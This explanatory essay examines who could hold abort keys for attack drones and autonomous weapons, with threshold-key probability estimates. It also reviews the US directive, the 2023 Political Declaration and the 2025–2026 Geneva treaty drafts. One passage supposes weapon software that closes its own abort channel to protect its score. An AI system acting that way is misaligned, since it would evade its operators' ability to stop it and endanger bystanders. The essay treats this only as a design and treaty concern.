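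A false abort of one attack drone wastes a cheap machine, while a stolen code that disabled a country's nuclear missiles could remove its deterrent within hours. But if the same code stops every drone in a fleet, the objection to abort codes on missiles also applies to drones.

### Who may hold a key

The operator knows the most about the mission and has the least reason to misuse an abort key. An operator-held key helps an outsider only if the outsider can reach the operator and the operator wants to help.

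An **ally** has good reason to want an abort key, because its troops may be in the drone's path. But it could also use the key to veto an attack it disliked for political reasons, so the owner might prefer to give it a key that works only near the ally's own forces.

A neutral body would have to judge an attack in seconds, usually with less information than the operator. Its neutrality would also suffer. If it stopped one side's drones more often, that side would accuse it of taking part in the war, and if it let a strike on a hospital proceed, people would ask why.

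An adversary with a general abort key would use it to stop every attack. It might instead receive a key that works only outside the war zone, where both sides want to avoid accidents. A neighbour such as Estonia could use the same kind of key to disarm stray drones over its own territory. Such a key, like a beacon that switches on only in certain zones, fails if the drone has lost track of its position, which may be why it strayed.

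Instead of trusting one holder, a state could require several to agree. Suppose there are ten holders, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of losing its key to an enemy, independently of the others. If any single key can stop the fleet, the chance that an enemy gets one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent

If an order needs three keys, the enemy has to compromise at least three of the ten holders. The binomial formula gives

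1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10(0.01)(0.99)⁹ − 45(0.01)²(0.99)⁸ = 0.011 percent

This is about one chance in 8,800 a year. The drawback is delay. Suppose each holder takes two minutes on average to check and approve an order, and that these times follow an exponential distribution.

| Keys needed | Yearly chance that an enemy has enough | Average wait for approval | Approved within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 9.6% | 12 seconds | 99% |
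| 2 of 10 | 0.4% | 25 seconds | 95% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.01% | 40 seconds | 82% |

A drone moving at 20 metres a second covers 240 metres while waiting for one approval and about 800 while waiting for three. At that speed, a merchant crew who first see a sea drone four kilometres away have 200 seconds before it reaches them. If they need 30 seconds to reach someone and another 60 to explain the problem, the 40 seconds for three approvals bring the total to 130. The abort order would then go out with the drone 1.4 kilometres away, which is enough if the order gets through on the first attempt.

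The calculation depends heavily on the keys being compromised independently. Ten governments might store their keys in the same commercial software. If there were even a 0.1 percent chance a year that one flaw exposed all ten, the risk with three keys would be about 0.11 percent, ten times the figure in the table. Using different equipment in each country would reduce that risk, but adding more holders would not.

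### Keys and commands that limit the damage

Giving each drone its own abort key limits the damage if one is captured, as separate keys do for identification. But the person sending the abort must then know which drone is approaching, and a ship's crew can seldom read a number painted on the drone's side. A thief who copied the owner's list of keys could still stop the whole fleet.

Public-key signatures deal better with the capture of a drone, because each drone would carry only the public key and the signing key would never leave headquarters. The key holders could also sign jointly, so the drone checks a single signature however many approvals the order needed. Every order must include the time or a serial number to prevent replays.

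A signed order takes longer to send than a simple code. At 160 bits a second, the rate in Frankel's calculation, a 32-bit code takes a fifth of a second. An order with a 512-bit signature and 100 bits for the time and the command takes nearly four seconds, which is usually acceptable.

A stolen key is less useful if it expires. If the ten holders replaced their keys every month, an enemy would have to steal three in the same month. If the yearly risk of theft is spread evenly across the months, the chance of that falls to about one in 1.2 million a year. This assumes that stealing one key does not give the thief access to its replacement.

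A stray drone can outlast its abort codes if they expire. The Ukrainian-made boat that a fisherman found in a Greek cave in May 2026 might have been adrift for a long time. If its receiver had accepted only codes from the week of its launch, even its owner could not have disarmed it by radio. A drone with expiring codes therefore needs a fuse that goes dead by itself, preferably before the last code expires.

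The abort command can also be designed to do less damage if it is stolen. If an enemy sends a stolen "crash" order to 100 drones in the air, the owner loses all 100. A stolen "hold fire for ten minutes" order spoils the attack, but drones with enough fuel can strike later or go home, and the operator has time to check whether the order was genuine. The two orders have the same result for a drone with five minutes of battery left.

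A "hold fire" order has to trigger an action that suits each machine. A quadcopter can hover, but an explosive boat has to turn away or cut its engine, because it will still ram a ship at 20 metres a second if it only switches off its fuse. An enemy could also keep repeating the order, so the owner might have each drone accept only one hold per flight. Anyone who surrendered after that hold ended would then have to rely on the operator to call off the attack.

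More drastic commands can require more keys. Any one of the ten holders might order a ten-minute hold, while an order to crash or self-destruct would need three of them. On the earlier assumptions, an enemy would have a 9.6 percent chance a year of gaining the ability to delay attacks and a 0.01 percent chance of gaining the ability to destroy the fleet. Someone in the drone's path would wait an average of 12 seconds for the hold, and the other holders would then have ten minutes to decide what to do next.

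## What governments have written into policy and treaty drafts

An outsider can hold an abort key only if a government agrees to issue one, and no government appears to have publicly promised to do so. Several official texts on autonomous weapons require that someone be able to stop the weapon, but that person always belongs to the side that launched it.

### The American directive

The most detailed public policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It first appeared in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023.

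Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and geographic area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander lets an autonomous sea drone hunt warships for six hours in a square 20 kilometres on each side. If jamming cuts the link in the first minute, the drone can keep hunting for the rest of the six hours and still comply with the limits on time and area. The area limit protects ferries outside the square, but the safety of any ferry inside it depends on the software's ability to tell it from a warship.

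A separate rule covers lost communications with *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link, it must not choose a new target, but it may still attack the one already selected.

The lost-link rule doesn't cover fully autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against objects such as missiles, so a Patriot battery guarding an airfield would probably be exempt.

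The directive also requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, but only for trained operators. Designers must guard against interference by unauthorised parties, so before adding a receiver for abort signals from neutral ships, they would have to show that an enemy couldn't exploit it. No clause requires a weapon to broadcast its owner's identity or respond when contacted.

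On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. According to the Chinese news report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (凤凰网, 2026), the government had not published a new version by late September. There was still no sign of one in early December, though the department may have finished a version without releasing it.

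Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to tighten the directive's definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The confusion could affect bystanders, since the lost-link rule applies to semi-autonomous weapons but not to operator-supervised autonomous ones.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

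The United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

The declaration asks states to build in safeguards against failure, including the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The wording closely follows a principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 for its own artificial intelligence.

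That condition excludes many cases in which an outsider would want an abort. If soldiers surrender while a drone is heading for their trench, the drone may be doing exactly what its designers intended. The declaration also sets no deadline for deactivation and gives nobody outside the state a right to request it.

The declaration's future is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to the training and assistance "previously done" under it and suggests that a separate series of summits on military AI could take over some of that work.

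### "Deactivated in a timely manner"

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose mine protocol already requires some mines to self-deactivate. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted "elements" for a possible agreement.

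The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, dated 18 December, lists five measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control. The fourth is that the weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner", have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both.

Because of the "and/or", a weapon with no radio receiver would comply if it had a timer that disabled its fuse. The draft doesn't define "timely". A one-minute delay would be short for a munition that circles for two hours, but too long for a drone less than a minute from its target. The measure is only a recommendation, since the draft uses "should" here and "must" elsewhere.

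Another of the five measures is to prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. If a state counted the abort channel as one of those parameters, the measure would rule out software that closes the channel to protect its score. The remaining measures cover the chain of command and limits on the duration, area, targets and number of engagements.

The draft does very little for outsiders. It requires states to have effective mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. Because these mechanisms are internal, Bulgaria could not have used the clause to demand Russian or Ukrainian records after the Black Sea attacks. The draft also encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews, but this is voluntary.

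The draft covers only autonomous weapons, so it probably excludes the remotely controlled naval drone that drifted to Constanța, unless that drone also had an autonomous attack mode. In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm arms control research institute. Even with that word, the draft covers weapons that only damage objects.

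### Whether the measure survived September

The deactivation measure was still in the draft on 1 September 2026, during the expert group's final session. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the meeting, urged states to keep it. Two days later the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revision. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, the chair describes the main changes and does not mention deleting the measure.

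American and Russian diplomats then worked on the text for roughly 15 hours, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays an investigation by *The Washington Post*. Each country had about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and some of the changes came in a closed session with the cameras off. The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, after stopping the clock to keep the official date at the 4th.

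Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references deleted from the final report, including those to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. NV's list adds a requirement that people verify targets identified by artificial intelligence before a strike. Neither list includes deactivation.

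Two other signs suggest that the deactivation measure survived. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye commented on the last day on paragraph 36D, which dealt with mission parameters, so the list of control measures was still in the text. In the December draft, deactivation came directly after mission parameters in that list. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the chair saying that the adopted report still specifies how people exercise control.

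The measure therefore probably survived in some form. But the published accounts don't confirm this, because neither list of deletions is presented as complete and the chair's summary doesn't mention deactivation.

Some of the confirmed deletions also affect outsiders. One is traceability, which here usually means being able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision. That could help a government prove that a strike was an accident. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also narrowed the applicable law to international humanitarian law. The duty of "due regard" for civil aircraft comes from aviation law, and most rules about sharing the sea with merchant ships come from maritime law. Those duties still exist, but the text no longer links them to autonomous weapons.

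The American position looks odd because the Pentagon's principles for artificial intelligence include "traceable" and "reliable". The reason may be legal. The chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not consider such words agreed terms of humanitarian law, and the American delegate said the main remaining task was to state the law accurately, given that countries are party to different treaties. But the Pentagon was also due to replace its directive that week, and a weaker international text would leave it freer to change its own rules.

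### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group's report went to a review conference of all the parties, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

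Early in the week, a clear majority backed a 2028 deadline for a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters gave up more and more of this proposal on the final night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. the text contained neither.

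The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide after the drafting whether to make it legally binding, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Any party can therefore block the drafting and, later, a binding result. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

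### Why governments disagree

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for further prohibitions. It says these weapons can reduce the harm war does, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Türkiye accepted the September report on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use.

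The United States prefers voluntary norms. It voted against a broader UN resolution on military AI, which it said risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

The argument that existing law is enough has some merit for aborts. Additional Protocol I already obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. But this must become apparent to someone who can still stop the attack, and if the weapon has no communications link, there may be no such person. The general duty to take precautions may forbid using such a weapon where surrender is likely, but lawyers can dispute what that duty requires. A rule that every weapon must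 have a working abort receiver would be much easier to check.

Austria made a related case for binding rules at the preparatory meeting. It argued that without them each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion not aimed at a treaty would not resolve the remaining disputes. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states supported negotiations by September, including 70 of the 128 parties to the convention. Jurist cites a November count of 98, but that includes states that were only open to a binding instrument.

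The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that goes further than the September draft (ICRC 2026). It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military *by nature*, such as tanks and warships. A merchant ship normally becomes a lawful target only through what it does, for example by carrying weapons for one side.

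Banning autonomous weapons from targeting people, or merchant ships whatever they carry, would help outsiders without adding any equipment to the weapons. The software would seldom have to judge whether a soldier was surrendering, although a tank crew might still want to surrender. It could also still mistake a fishing boat for a warship, and the boat's crew would have no way to correct it.

Campaigners stress accountability and the pace of deployment. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told *The Washington Post* that weaker rules would mean more harm to civilians and a faster move to automated warfare. After the November decision, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement" that would prolong the talks for years. Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules will have to pursue them in other forums, as supporters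 of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Russia considers such forums counterproductive, and a treaty it refused to join would not apply to its drones.

### No beacons, hails or outside keys

The December 2025 draft does not provide for an identity beacon, a duty to answer a hail, or an abort that an outsider could order. Published accounts of the later drafts mention none of these.

| Text | Identity | Contact | Abort | Who controls it |
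|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | None | Operator input if the weapon can't keep within its limits | Ends the engagement if there is no such input; operators can deactivate functions | Operator |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | None | None | Deactivation after unintended behaviour | State using the system |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | None | None | Timely deactivation, a self-acting mechanism, or both | State using the weapon |
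| Geneva report, September 2026 | None reported | None reported | Probably similar to the draft | State using the weapon |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Open | Open | Open | Open |

There also appears to be no public report of a working paper proposing any of the three. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five papers for the 2026 sessions, from Egypt, Türkiye, the Red Cross, the chair and a group called the Human Flag Association. The Red Cross's summary of its paper highlights the two restrictions on targets and does not mention signalling equipment.

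The omission stems partly from how the talks began. Negotiators have spent more than a decade on how much control a commander must have over a weapon, so their measures address the relationship between the commander and the machine. Whether a neutral captain can contact either of them is closer to the work of the shipping and aviation agencies, whose rules largely exempt military craft.

The new mandate leaves the content of the instrument open, so in 2027 a state could still propose a duty to answer hails, but any other party could block it. Two governments could avoid that obstacle by signing an autonomous incidents agreement of the kind Horowitz and Scharre proposed, without the other 126 parties.
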